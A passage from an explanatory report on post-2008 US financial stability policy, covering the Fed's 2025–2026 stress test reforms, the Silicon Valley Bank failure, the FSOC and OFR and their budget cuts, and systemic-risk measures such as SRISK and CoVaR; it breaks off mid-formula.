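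This is good evidence that banks game the test, but they did it without seeing the full models, and supervisors eventually caught them. It does not show how much more banks would game the test if the Fed published the models. Barr (2025) dissented from the Fed's proposal to do so. In *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, he complains that the Fed acknowledged that gaming would increase but did not try to estimate its effect on capital.

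Barr also fears a "model monoculture", in which banks would spend less on their own risk management and crowd into whatever assets the Fed's models treated leniently. An error in one model could then become a weakness at every large bank. No one has yet shown that the stress tests have caused this. It is plausible, though, because before 2007 banks accumulated top-rated mortgage securities while their risk managers watched for low-rated ones.

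Barr also worries that public comment will only push requirements down, since banks will object where a model is too harsh and keep quiet where it is too lenient. He points out that the proposed new models for credit, market and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios in the 2024 or 2025 test by about one percentage point, or roughly $115 billion. The Board answered that changes to its revenue model would largely offset this. Barr doubts that the offset will last, because the revenue model would rely partly on banks' own estimates. The $115 billion is a reason to watch the Fed's modelling choices, but it is little evidence of how public comment affects requirements, because the Fed made those choices before receiving any comments.

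Barr cites the outdated test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac faced before 2008 as a precedent for a test that cannot keep up. The Fed can still update its models under the new process, but it has to ask for comment on every important change, which will slow its response to new risks.

### The new rules

| Date | What the Fed did |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Proposed averaging each bank's results over two years |
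| October 2025 | Proposed publishing its models and scenarios for comment every year |
| February 2026 | Froze stress capital buffers until 2027 |
| June 2026 | Published the 2026 results, with no effect on requirements |
| September 2026 | Adopted final rules on averaging and public comment |

The Fed froze the stress test capital buffers so that it could calculate the next ones with models the public had commented on. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test*, Barr (2026) dissented from keeping the current buffers at "outdated levels".

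In the June 2026 test, 32 banks lost more than $708 billion in a hypothetical severe global recession. The losses included about $200 billion on credit cards, $160 billion on business loans and $75 billion on commercial property. The banks' combined capital ratio fell by 1.6 percentage points, from 12.8 to 11.2 percent, and every bank stayed above its minimum. Campbell (2026) reports in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that this was the smallest fall since the Fed reformed the test in 2020.

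The good result came from higher interest income rather than safer lending. Compared with 2025, interest income added 0.5 points to the banks' capital, while higher loan losses took off about 0.2 points and smaller gains on securities took off another 0.2. Projected income rose partly because the Fed's models project more income in a recession for banks that have recently earned more. The severity of the scenario is meant to counteract good times, but this part of the model improves the results after good times.

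The Board adopted the final rules on September 30 by 6 votes to 1, according to Campbell's *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (2026). According to 鲍's Chinese-language report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, the Fed will ask for public comment each year on its scenarios and on any important model changes. It will also test banks with large trading businesses against two different market shocks and count the larger loss. This should make the test somewhat harder to game, because a hedge against one shock may not help with the other.

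Averaging begins in 2028. The Fed expects the rules to halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their overall level. If Bank A's fall in capital rose from 3.5 to 4.5 points and stayed there, its buffer would rise by half a point in each of two years instead of a full point at once. That makes planning easier, but a bank whose risks have grown gets an extra year before it has to hold enough capital.

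Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, would rather separate the test from the capital requirement. Most banks would have a fixed buffer of 2.5 percent, and banks with large trading businesses would have a higher one. The Fed could then change its models and scenarios freely, since it would no longer have a legal reason to publish them for comment. Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the think tank Better Markets, also wants the Fed to stop using the test to set capital requirements and use it to find weaknesses instead.

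This would address several complaints by giving banks a stable requirement and supervisors a test that banks could not predict. But requirements would fit individual banks less closely. A bad result would also matter only if supervisors acted on it, and they were slow to act on much plainer warnings at Silicon Valley Bank.

### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology companies and the venture capital firms that invested in them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put most of the new money into long-term securities. These had little risk of default but would lose value if interest rates rose. A ten-year bond that pays 1.5 percent a year is worth about 80 cents on the dollar once new ten-year bonds pay 4 percent. Rates rose quickly in 2022, losses built up on securities the bank had not yet sold, and its customers began to withdraw money.

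On March 8, 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and wanted to raise $2.25 billion of capital. Most of its deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, and many depositors belonged to the same network of investors and companies. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money the next day. The Federal Reserve's review of the failure, published that April, compares the run with estimates for two banks that failed in 2008.

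| Bank | Deposits withdrawn | Period | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Mutual, 2008 | $19 billion | 16 days | $1.2 billion |
| Wachovia, 2008 | About $10 billion | 8 days | About $1.3 billion |
| Silicon Valley Bank, March 9, 2023 | Over $40 billion | 1 day | Over $40 billion |

The bank's managers expected depositors to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10. With the previous day's withdrawals, that would have been about 85 percent of the bank's deposits. California's regulator closed the bank that day. The bank had not tested in 2022 whether it could borrow from the Fed's discount window, and it did not have the right collateral in place. The Fed's reviewers think that better preparation would probably not have saved the bank but could have made its failure more orderly.

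New York's regulator closed Signature Bank on March 12, and federal authorities promised that day to protect all depositors there and at Silicon Valley Bank. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* suggests that the risk to the system came from runs spreading to other banks, rather than from other firms' direct dealings with Silicon Valley Bank. The Fed's annual test measures capital and does not simulate a run. Barr notes that it also leaves out the contagion that would follow if several large banks got into trouble at once.

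### What the annual test would have shown

Silicon Valley Bank grew past $100 billion in assets in 2021. A 2018 law had removed the yearly stress-test requirement for banks of that size. The bank did not take the 2022 test, and the next regular round for such banks was in 2024.

Testing the bank in 2022 would probably not have helped. The Fed's main scenario is a deep recession, in which interest rates normally fall or stay low, so the bank's securities would have held their value or gained. Steven Kelly of Yale, quoted in CU Times' *Fed's Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023), doubted that a stress test was the right tool for problems with the bank's whole business model. But he thought the Fed should have added rising rates to the 2022 test. The Fed had announced that year's scenarios only weeks before it began raising rates in March, when the danger was already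 clear.

The bank's official capital gave no warning either. The Virginia Bankers Association's *SVB Primer* points out that the bank was well capitalized even when it failed, as Bear Stearns had been by its regulators' measure in 2008.

The Fed has since run other scenarios, including one that combines inflation with a stagnant economy, but they do not affect capital requirements. The main scenario for 2026 is a recession in which the three-month Treasury rate falls by 3.6 percentage points to 0.1 percent and the ten-year rate falls by 1.8 points to 2.3 percent. Those declines would raise the value of a portfolio of long-term bonds like Silicon Valley Bank's.

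### What the supervisors had found

Examiners knew far more about the bank than they could have learned from any recession scenario. When it failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, which are formal notices of problems a bank must fix. That was about three times as many as similar banks had. The table draws on the review's summary and on a more detailed chapter, the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*.

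| When | What supervisors found | How they responded |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 to 2022 | Weak management of interest-rate risk | Informal advice in three yearly examinations |
| November 2021 | Basic flaws in the bank's liquidity stress tests and emergency funding plan | Six findings, but liquidity ratings stayed satisfactory or better |
| May 2022 | Inadequate board oversight, risk management and internal audit | Three findings, then a downgrade in August |
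| From July 2022 | Repeated failures in the bank's own liquidity stress test | Accepted the bank's view that the shortfall was "operational" |
| November 2022 | Unreliable models of interest-rate risk | One finding and a planned downgrade, not final when the bank failed |

Supervisors also spent more than seven months preparing an informal agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its main weaknesses. The bank failed before they delivered it.

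Silicon Valley Bank's managers changed their assumptions instead of reducing the risk. After the bank failed its liquidity tests, they were slow to arrange more funding and switched to milder assumptions. The bank had also been breaking its own limits on interest-rate risk on and off since 2017. In April 2022 it dealt with a breach by changing its model's assumption about how long depositors would stay, and around the same time it removed hedges that would have paid off as rates rose. Lehman Brothers had also used its own assumptions to pass a run test in 2008, but Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had full authority to overrule the bank.

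### Seeing the risk or acting on it

The review blames supervisors for both kinds of failure, and the balance differs from one risk to another.

Supervisors had seen enough of the bank's liquidity and governance problems to act, but they wanted more evidence first. The bank's liquidity shortfall in 2022 broke a federal rule, and the reviewers say that supervisors should have ordered the bank to fix it at once. Local examiners usually sought agreement from Fed staff in Washington before changing a rating, and they hesitated to downgrade a bank that was still profitable and that an earlier, smaller team had recently called satisfactory.

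Supervisors saw much less of the interest-rate risk at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB). While the bank had less than $100 billion of assets, one examiner typically covered several subjects, such as liquidity, interest rates and investments. A standard measure also counted the bank's large uninsured deposits as stable funding. Supervisors did not treat interest rates as a material risk there until late 2022. A later review, reported in Banking Exchange's *Federal Reserve Should Have Scrutinized SVB's Interest Rate Risk*, faults the Fed for never doing a dedicated examination of that risk despite warnings about rising rates.

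Some of those warnings came from inside the Fed. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, another chapter of its review, an internal risk council planned to make interest rates a watch area in August 2022. On February 14, 2023, less than a month before the run, a meeting with the Board covered the effects of rising rates, with specific reference to Silicon Valley Bank.

In August 2022 the examiners, their managers and staff in Washington had all agreed that Silicon Valley Bank's safety did not appear to be threatened. They had not seen that losses on its securities could frighten depositors, whose withdrawals would then force it to sell the securities and take the losses. Still, the larger failure seems to have been not acting on the problems they had found. In 2008 officials often had no way to look up who was exposed to whom, but this time the main facts were in the bank's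 own reports and the supervisors' files. Stronger action on the liquidity findings alone would have given the bank a better chance, even if nobody had foreseen how fast it could fail.

The reviewers partly blame the 2018 law and the lighter supervision that followed. The record partly supports them. The bank did not have to meet the stricter liquidity rules until July 2022, and supervisors were reluctant to apply large-bank standards early. But the practices that supervisors criticized in November 2021 also fell short of guidance for banks of every size, and supervisors did not promptly enforce the stricter rules once the bank broke them. The Federal Reserve (2023) also cautions that its staff wrote the review with hindsight and in less than seven weeks.

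A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) argued that tougher supervision and more rules would not be enough, because examiners needed to focus on the risks that can bring a bank down. The open findings support this. In the three months before the run, supervisors sent the bank new findings on information security, cybersecurity, software development and management of outside suppliers.

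## The Office of Financial Research and the Financial Stability Oversight Council

The stress tests cover large banks, but Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers, AIG and the Reserve Primary Fund were all nonbanks. In 2008 no agency was responsible for knowing how such firms were linked to one another or to the banks. The Dodd-Frank Act gave that job to two new bodies in 2010. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) brings the financial regulators together under the Treasury Secretary, and the Office of Financial Research (OFR) provides them with data and analysis.

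### A council that recommends

The council has ten voting members: the Treasury Secretary, the heads of eight federal agencies and an insurance expert whom the President appoints. The director of the research office, the head of the Federal Insurance Office and three state regulators attend without a vote. The President's Working Group, which did some of the council's work before 2008, had only four members. The council must meet at least four times a year and report annually to Congress on emerging threats.

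After the crisis, some people wanted a single regulator for systemic risk. Congress instead created a council that cannot regulate anyone, as the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025) explains. If the council finds a dangerous activity, it can recommend that the responsible agency act or ask Congress for a law. It has used its formal procedure for advising an agency once, in 2012, when it recommended reforms to money market funds. The SEC's chair reportedly asked for this because most of the SEC's commissioners would not vote for reform, though the SEC did later act.

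The council's strongest power is designation, which places a nonbank under the Federal Reserve's supervision if its distress could threaten the financial system. Designation takes a two-thirds vote, and the Treasury Secretary can block it. The council has designated four firms this way.

| Firm | Designated | Released |
|---|---|---|
| AIG | July 2013 | September 2017 |
| General Electric Capital | July 2013 | June 2016 |
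| Prudential Financial | September 2013 | October 2018 |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016, by a court |

General Electric Capital shrank as the law's supporters had hoped designated firms would, selling $272 billion of assets and cutting its short-term funding by 86 percent before the council released it from designation. Prudential's assets, however, grew between its designation and its release. The Fed also never finished the special rules it was supposed to apply to these firms. There is no public record of the council considering another firm since 2014, so a large nonbank today faces much the same federal supervision as it would have before the crisis.

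The council's annual reports have had little effect either. They run to hundreds of pages, and their recommendations are mostly for agencies to keep monitoring a risk or continue existing plans. The 2022 report described the danger of rising interest rates in a text box on page 38, but regulators took no public action before Silicon Valley Bank failed the next spring. The Congressional Research Service suggests that a report listing every possible threat doesn't prioritize any of them. A more prominent warning might not have changed much, though, since the bank's supervisors had been slow to act on problems they had already found.

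### An office that can demand data

The research office has unusually broad powers to collect information. Under the U.S. Code's *Purpose and duties of the Office*, it can require reports from any financial company to judge whether the company, or a market it trades in, threatens financial stability. It can enforce a request with a subpoena. The data it may legally collect include the names of a firm's counterparties. An office with these powers could have ordered the bond insurers to hand over the customer list that Geithner could not get in January 2008.

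Before asking a regulated firm for data, the office must consult the firm's regulators and use their data whenever possible. This spares firms from reporting the same thing twice, but it also means the office has to negotiate with other agencies first.

Bank holding companies with more than $250 billion of assets pay fees that fund both bodies. Designated nonbanks would pay too, but there are none. The office therefore does not depend on Congress for money each year, but it has much less protection from the Treasury, where it is based. The U.S. Code's *Office of Financial Research established* gives the director a six-year term and sole discretion over how to do the job, but requires the director to set the budget and staffing "in consultation with" the Treasury Secretary. No director has served a full term, and the office has not had a Senate-confirmed director since 2022.

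### The legal entity identifier

When Lehman failed, every firm that had dealt with it needed to know how much it stood to lose across all of Lehman's companies, but many could not work this out. Money and Banking's *Managing Risk and Complexity* (2017) remarks that even an informed observer might have assumed a bank's chief executive could get the figure by pushing a button.

Suppose a bank's derivatives desk had a $40 million claim on a Lehman company in London and recorded it under a data vendor's code. Its repo desk had a $25 million claim on Lehman's New York dealer under a number assigned by a regulator, and its bond desk held $15 million of the parent company's debt under a third code. The bank's computers would show three unrelated customers, the largest owing $40 million, when the bank had $80 million at stake with one group. A regulator adding up the exposures of 20 banks would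 have had the same trouble with each of them.

The legal entity identifier solves this by giving each company one permanent code that anyone can look up for free. If the records also show who owns each company, the bank's computers can add the three claims together.

Such a code would have been useful long before 2008, but nobody had a good reason to go first. Couillault, Mizuguchi and Reed (2017) explain in *Collective Action* that data vendors made money from their own codes, while any bank that switched early would bear the cost of a system that was mainly useful once others joined. Regulators made the problem worse by issuing more codes. The International Organization for Standardization received a request to develop a common identifier in 2001, but the request made no progress for several years.

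The research office called for a common code in November 2010. The leaders of the G20 group of large economies endorsed a global plan in June 2012, and an international committee of regulators began overseeing the system in January 2013. Derivatives markets adopted the code first, so a regulator reading a trade report can identify the company on each side. The committee did not issue guidance on recording who owns whom until January 2016. Without ownership records, the imaginary bank could have used the code to identify the three companies that owed it money, but not to learn that all three belonged to Lehman.

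By September 2025 the system had issued almost 3.1 million codes worldwide. The Office of Financial Research has urged regulators to require them everywhere, but regulators still decide whether to do so. Someone also still has to ask firms for their exposures, which the Fed apparently never did in Lehman's case.

### Seeing the whole repo market

Repo lenders brought down Bear Stearns in March 2008, but regulators did not get transaction data on the whole repo market until July 2025. The market has three main parts. The amounts below are daily averages for the third quarter of 2025, from the Office of Financial Research's *Sizing the U.S. Repo Market* (2025).

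| Part of the market | How a trade works | Who collects the data | Data available from | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tri-party | A clearing bank, now BNY, handles the cash and securities for both sides | New York Fed | 2015 or earlier | $3.1 trillion |
| Centrally cleared | A clearing house guarantees the trade | OFR | 2018 | $4.4 trillion |
| Uncleared bilateral | Borrower and lender deal directly with each other | OFR | December 2024, with more firms from July 2025 | $5.0 trillion |

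The office adopted its rule to collect data on centrally cleared repo in February 2019, almost 11 years after Bear Stearns collapsed. The New York Fed uses these data to help calculate the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, a benchmark for many loans and other contracts.

Collecting data on the uncleared trades took longer. The Office of Financial Research's *Non-centrally Cleared Bilateral Repo Data* describes how the office collected data from volunteer dealers for three days in June 2022. The office proposed a permanent collection in January 2023 and adopted the rule in May 2024. Securities dealers began sending daily reports that December, and other large participants followed in July 2025. The process took about three years from pilot to full reporting, so most of the 17-year delay came before the pilot. The staff cuts of 2018 may have contributed, but the office was already eight years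 old by then.

The office put the whole repo market at $12.6 trillion, about $700 billion more than earlier estimates. Risk.net's headline, *Opaque NCCBR market twice as big as regulators expected*, suggests a much bigger surprise in the uncleared part. The size of that surprise depends on which earlier estimate is used, since Brookings' *What is the Office of Financial Research?* cites Federal Reserve figures that had already put the uncleared part at $4.6 trillion.

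In *Who Participates in Repo?*, Cenicola, Friedrichs and colleagues (2026) use the new data to trace where the cash comes from and where it goes. In the second half of 2025, money market funds lent more than $2.9 trillion. Hedge funds borrowed $1.8 trillion more than they lent, mostly from dealers and banks acting as intermediaries between the two groups. Cenicola and colleagues also note that the haircut on uncleared trades is often zero, which lets a borrower buy securities with almost none of its own money.

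With daily reports naming both sides of each trade, Fed staff could have started to work out during the run which lenders were leaving Bear Stearns. Instead, they were still waiting for figures three months later.

### Supporting the council

The office answers the council's research requests and would collect information on any nonbank the council considered designating. It also runs public monitors of money market funds, hedge funds, short-term funding and large banks, and publishes an index of financial stress.

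In 2023 the Office of Financial Research opened a shared computing platform, the Joint Analysis Data Environment, where staff from different agencies could analyse the same data. In fiscal 2024 it added users from the council's member agencies and more datasets for research projects that the council had approved. The platform was a sensible response to the kind of trouble the Fed and the SEC had sharing information in 2008. The office has since closed it to save money, but kept a separate platform for its own staff.

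### Rising and falling budgets

The office grew after 2010, and its budget reached $94.9 million in fiscal 2016, which ended on September 30 of that year. American Banker's *Pink slips coming for major portion of Dodd-Frank agency staff* reported that in May 2017 the first Trump administration proposed cutting a quarter of the budget and up to 84 jobs, about 38 percent of the staff. The workforce fell from 210 to 152 during fiscal 2018, and the office cut another 40 positions soon afterwards. A Treasury spokesman told Reuters, in a report carried by Mortgage Professional America, that the aim was a more efficient organisation.

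The Biden administration rebuilt the Office of Financial Research, and the second Trump administration then cut it further than the first Trump administration had. The figures below come from the office's *Congressional Budget Justification and Annual Performance Plan and Report* for fiscal 2027. A full-time equivalent is one person's full-time work for a year.

| Fiscal year | Spending | Full-time equivalents |
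|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $70.5 million | 111 |
| 2022 | $76.7 million | 119 |
| 2023 | $98.9 million | 134 |
| 2024 | $119.1 million | 162 |
| 2025 | $100.5 million | 189 |
| 2026 (estimate) | $85.5 million | 72 |
| 2027 (estimate) | $61.962 million | 72 |

Republicans in Congress had tried to go further in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill that would have limited the fund that pays for both the office and the council to about $16 million. The two had expected to spend $136 million that year. Risk.net's *Saved by the Byrd?* describes this as zeroing out the office's funding. The bill did not explicitly eliminate that funding, but $16 million was roughly enough to run the council alone. The Senate parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in that kind of bill, and the final law left it out.

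The Treasury then made much of the reduction without a new law. Press reports give different staff counts, mainly because some use the number of people employed on a given day and others use the amount of staff time worked over a year.

| Count | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 205 | Employees in January 2025 |
| 196 | The Treasury's revised estimate of full-time equivalents for fiscal 2025 |
| 189 | Actual full-time equivalents in fiscal 2025 |
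| 109 | Employees at the end of September 2025 |
| About 100 | Employees in March 2026 |
| 72 | Planned full-time equivalents for fiscal 2026 and 2027 |
| 70 | The office's own employees within that 72 |

The Treasury Department's *Office of Financial Research*, a budget summary for fiscal 2026, says that the other two are Treasury lawyers. It also says that people leaving partway through the year could add up to 16 full-time equivalents to the 2026 total. The headcounts for January and September 2025 come from the office's annual report, as quoted in Kutler's *U.S. Treasury's Office of Financial Research Faces Cuts* (2026). The fall from 205 to 109 is the 47 percent reduction that the office reports for fiscal 2025. CFO Brew's *Treasury plans staff cuts at office that analyzes financial system risks* (2026) reports a halving and then a further 30 percent cut, which is the drop from about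 100 to 70.

The office's 2027 budget plan is $23.5 million below its 2026 estimate, but nearly all of the difference is severance pay and other one-time costs of cutting staff in 2026. Without those costs, spending would be about $62 million in both years, down 38 percent from 2025.

In March 2026 the office told its staff that layoffs would take effect by mid-May, according to Government Executive's *A federal office designed to stave off the next financial crisis*. Employees could instead resign and stay on paid leave through September. The Treasury's plan for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, assumes that the staff reduction is complete.

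The Financial Stability Oversight Council is shrinking too, from 36 full-time equivalents in 2024 to a planned 27 in fiscal 2026, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification*. Under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, it has put more emphasis on economic growth and lighter regulation. The Congressional Research Service's February 2026 note *Financial Stability and Economic Growth* calls this a more "hands off" approach.

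### Whether the office is needed

Senator Ted Cruz, who introduced bills to abolish the office in 2019, 2021 and 2023, argued that its work was redundant and that nobody properly oversaw its fees. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, also says that the office duplicates other agencies' work. This criticism has some merit. The Federal Reserve has its own financial stability division and publishes a stability report twice a year, and the council publishes another. Academics study the same questions, and others could rebuild any of the office's public monitors that use data anyone can obtain.

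Critics have also accused the Office of Financial Research of collecting data beyond its authority and exposing firms to privacy and cyber risks. Kutler replies that the law explicitly lets it collect the data and that it has never had a data breach. Daily reporting still imposes costs on the firms that trade uncleared repo. The office gave them some relief in 2025 by extending a deadline and granting certain firms a limited waiver.

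More than 50 former officials, academics and business leaders, including Ben Bernanke and Janet Yellen, defended the office in a letter to Congress in June 2025. Feldberg, in *This is not the time to disable our financial early warning system*, writes that the Treasury has no comparable expertise outside the office. He gives the example of private credit, a $2 trillion market in which investment funds lend directly to companies. The office, the council and the Fed have all said they lack the data to understand it fully. His example shows why somebody needs the power to collect such data, but a critic could fairly answer that the office has had that power since 2010.

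The case for the office is strongest where data must come from several kinds of firms at once. Other regulators mostly collect data from the firms or markets they oversee, which is why the Fed's survey of exposures to Bear Stearns left out money market funds. The Congressional Research Service notes that if the office closed, another agency would have to take over collecting the uncleared repo data, assuming one had the legal authority. The office's research would be much easier to replace than its data collection.

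The cuts follow this distinction only in part. Between fiscal 2025 and the 2027 plan, spending falls by 42 percent on the research centre and by 21 percent on the data centre. But the data centre loses a larger share of its staff than the research centre does, going from 29 people to 10 just after it took on daily reports from the largest and least visible part of the repo market. The technology staff who support both centres fall from 68 to 22. These figures are preliminary.

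## Measuring vulnerability: indicators, formulas and stability reports

To tell from daily repo reports and bank filings whether the financial system is becoming more fragile, someone has to choose which weaknesses to measure and decide what level of each is too high. In *Financial Stability Monitoring* (2013), Adrian, Covitz and Liang set out an approach that the Federal Reserve, where all three worked, still largely follows.

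Systemic-risk monitors look for vulnerabilities because shocks are hard to predict. Even opinions about which shocks are likely can change quickly. In a survey in the Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), none of the market contacts named an oil shock as a leading risk in autumn 2025, but 70 percent did the following spring.

Bernanke (2013), in *Monitoring the financial system*, conceded that neither the Fed nor economists in general had predicted the 2008 crisis. But he argued that the subprime market was fairly small, and that its collapse would have done much less damage without fragile short-term funding and poor securitization practices. On this view, monitors who had measured the fragility would not have needed to predict that subprime loans would expose it.

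### Why a fragile system can look safe

Adrian and colleagues use a simple model of the price of risk, the extra return that investors demand for holding risky assets. They assume that worse shocks raise this price, and raise it more when the financial system is more vulnerable. They also assume that when shocks are small, the price is lower in a more vulnerable system, because lenders with a lot of leverage and overnight funding can offer cheap credit.

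A made-up formula that fits these assumptions is p = 3 − v + (v × s). Here p is the price of risk in percentage points, v is the system's vulnerability and s is the size of the shock.

| Size of shock | Sturdy system (v = 1) | Fragile system (v = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 7 | 11 |

Suppose that in quiet times, risky borrowers pay an extra 1 percentage point of interest in a fragile financial system and 2 in a sturdy one. Anyone judging safety by market prices would wrongly conclude that the fragile system was safer. Economists call this the volatility paradox. Conditions before 2007 fit the pattern, as investors expected little volatility and accepted very small premiums on corporate bonds and several kinds of asset-backed securities.

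The model also suggests that firms don't fix the problem themselves because each gains from cheap overnight funding and may expect to get out before the others. If regulators reduce the vulnerability, credit becomes more expensive in quiet years, and the benefit appears only in a crisis.

But the model does not determine how much vulnerability officials should accept. Adrian and colleagues acknowledge that the best level depends on how likely shocks of different sizes are. The approach reduces the need for forecasts, but an official deciding whether banks need another point of capital must still judge how likely a large shock is, even without knowing what would cause it.

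Adrian and colleagues thought it mattered more to look for trouble early after the Dodd-Frank Act, because the law had restricted emergency help and left officials with fewer ways to stop a crisis. The Fed can no longer design an emergency loan for one failing firm, as it did for AIG, and the FDIC needs approval from Congress before it can guarantee bank debt as it did in October 2008.

### The Financial Stability Report

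The 2013 programme covered four areas: very large or closely connected firms, lending by nonbanks, asset markets, and borrowers outside finance. In each, staff looked for leverage, heavy use of short-term funding, close links between firms, and complexity. Warning signs in the repo market, for example, included growing volumes, collateral that was harder to sell, smaller haircuts, and less capital at dealers.

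Some of this required new information. In 2010 the Fed started a quarterly survey that asks securities dealers about the terms on which they lend to clients. Bernanke said that before the crisis the Fed had only very limited information on trends in those terms.

The Fed has published its assessment as the *Financial Stability Report* since November 2018. The report now groups vulnerabilities into four categories, shown below with their May 2026 readings.

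| Category | Main readings | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Asset valuations | Share prices high relative to earnings; house prices high relative to rents | Elevated |
| Borrowing by businesses and households | Debt relative to GDP at its lowest since the early 2000s | Moderate |
| Leverage in the financial sector | Hedge fund leverage and bank capital both near record highs | Notable |
| Funding risks | Banks much less reliant on uninsured deposits than in 2022 and early 2023 | Moderate |

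The report also describes how plausible shocks might spread through these weaknesses. The Fed uses the assessment when it decides on the countercyclical capital buffer, extra capital it can require from large banks when the risk of heavy losses is high.

Words like "notable" and "moderate" leave a lot to judgment. Aikman, Kiley and colleagues tried a more mechanical method in *Mapping Heat in the U.S. Financial System* (2015), combining 44 indicators of asset prices, borrowing and the health of financial firms into a heat map that showed imbalances growing through the mid-2000s. The Fed regularly updates the heat map for its own staff but does not publish the updates, according to *The OFR Financial System Vulnerabilities Monitor* (McLaughlin, Minson and colleagues, 2018). The public therefore learns that leverage is "notable" but not what reading would have made it "moderate", which makes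 the Fed's assessments hard to check afterwards.

Complexity and the links between firms were both on the 2013 list of weaknesses, but neither has its own category in the current report. Officials knew very little about those links in 2008, and a reader now has to piece them together from the other categories.

One advantage of a written report over a fixed set of indicators is that staff can add new topics quickly. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026), a Chinese-language account of the November 2026 edition of the Fed's report, describes how that edition covered borrowing for advanced computing. Companies had issued more than $680 billion of such debt by October 2026, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. Large technology firms have also committed to future lease payments and guaranteed other companies' obligations, so a downturn could hurt them far more than their balance sheets suggest. Banks had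 a similar problem in 2007 with promises to off-balance-sheet vehicles, but this time the Fed described the problem before a crisis.

The same edition puts hedge fund leverage at its highest since the data began in 2013. Hedge funds have roughly $11.8 trillion in gross assets, according to the OFR's *Calm Markets and Underlying Risks* (2026). Because the leverage data start in 2013, they don't show whether leverage is higher or lower than before the 2008 crisis.

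### SRISK: the capital a firm would lack

The stability report assesses the system as a whole. Other measures estimate how much each firm adds to the danger, mostly from share prices and published accounts. One of the best known is SRISK, which Christian Brownlees and Robert Engle published in 2017. It is the capital that a firm would lack if the stock market crashed:

SRISK = kD − (1 − k) × W × (1 − LRMES)

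- D is the book value of the firm's debt.
- W is the current market value of its shares.
- k is the share of its assets that the firm should fund with capital, often 8 percent.
- LRMES, the long-run marginal expected shortfall, is the fraction of its share value that the firm would probably lose in a severe market crash, for example a 40 percent fall over six months.

If a firm has debt of 900 and shares worth 100, and its shares would lose half their value in the crash, the formula gives (0.08 × 900) − (0.92 × 100 × 0.5) = 72 − 46 = 26.

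The table does the same sum in steps, then repeats it for a boom that has doubled the firm's share price.

| | Normal share price | After a share boom |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 900 | 900 |
| Shares today | 100 | 200 |
| Shares after losing half their value | 50 | 100 |
| Assets after the crash (debt plus shares) | 950 | 1,000 |
| Capital needed at 8% | 76 | 80 |
| Shortfall | 26 | None (20 to spare) |

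The firm has the same debt in both columns, but its shortfall disappears because investors have become more optimistic. That is a serious weakness in an early-warning measure, since optimism is normal before a crisis. LRMES can have the same problem, because analysts estimate it from how the firm's shares have moved with the market, and a long calm period may contain few useful examples of sharp market falls.

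SRISK is still useful because it needs no confidential data. An analyst can calculate it every day for any firm with traded shares, including insurers and securities dealers that do not take the Fed's annual stress test. Brownlees and Engle calculate the system's total by adding up the shortfalls without subtracting other firms' spare capital, because a healthy firm is unlikely to give that capital to a failing one in a crisis.

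### CoVaR: the system's losses when one firm is in distress

SRISK estimates how a market crash would affect a firm. CoVaR, which Adrian developed with Markus Brunnermeier, measures how large the whole system's losses tend to be when a particular firm is in distress. CoVaR builds on value at risk (VaR), a common measure of how much a firm could lose. If a bank's monthly VaR at the 5 percent level is $1 billion, it has a 5 percent chance of losing at least $1 billion in a month.

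Write Lᵢ for the loss of firm i and Lₛ for the loss of the financial system. The two measures are then:

P(Lᵢ ≥ VaRᵢ) = 5%

P(Lₛ ≥ CoVaRᵢ, given that Lᵢ = VaRᵢ) = 5%

CoVaR is the system's value at risk when firm i is having a very bad month. To find how much the firm matters, analysts subtract the system's value at risk when firm i is having a typical month. The difference is called ΔCoVaR ("delta CoVaR").

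Suppose that when a bank has a typical month, the financial system has a 5 percent chance of losing at least 6 percent of its market value. When the bank is in distress, the system has a 5 percent chance of losing at least 10 percent. The bank's ΔCoVaR is the difference between the two losses, 4 percentage points.

Those 4 points do not prove that the bank causes the extra losses, because it may own the same assets as everyone else. In that case, rescuing it would not help the others much. A supervisor needs information on exposures to tell the difference. Adrian and colleagues also caution that all measures derived from market prices, including CoVaR, partly reflect how much investors currently charge for risk in general, which may have little to do with any one firm.

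Some measures rely less on investors' opinions. Adrian and colleagues cite a study of Brazilian banks in 2007 and 2008 that used data on who owed money to whom. These exposures mattered more than a bank's size in determining how much the bank added to systemic risk. The New York Fed also calculates an index of how vulnerable banks are to forced sales. According to its research blog, Liberty Street Economics, the index combines the banking system's size, its leverage and how similar the banks are. The index rose in 2022, mainly because banks' leverage was higher when calculated at current market values, which reflect the kind of loss that Silicon Valley Bank's official capital ratio left out.

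### Measuring stress as it happens

The Office of Financial Research measures present stress separately from future vulnerability. Its Financial Stress Index measures how badly markets are functioning on a given day. Staff calculate it after each US trading day from 33 market variables and publish it two business days later. The variables cover credit, share valuations, funding, safe assets and volatility, in the United States and abroad.

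Monin (2019), in *The OFR Financial Stress Index*, explains the method. For each variable, staff subtract its average up to that day and divide by its standard deviation, a measure of how much it usually varies. This puts a yield and an exchange rate on the same scale. A statistical procedure then looks for a single common factor behind all the movements. It chooses the weights wᵢ and the factor f to make the sum of (xᵢ − wᵢ × f)² as small as possible across all variables and days, where xᵢ is a variable's rescaled value. Variables that usually move with the others get larger weights. The index for the day is:

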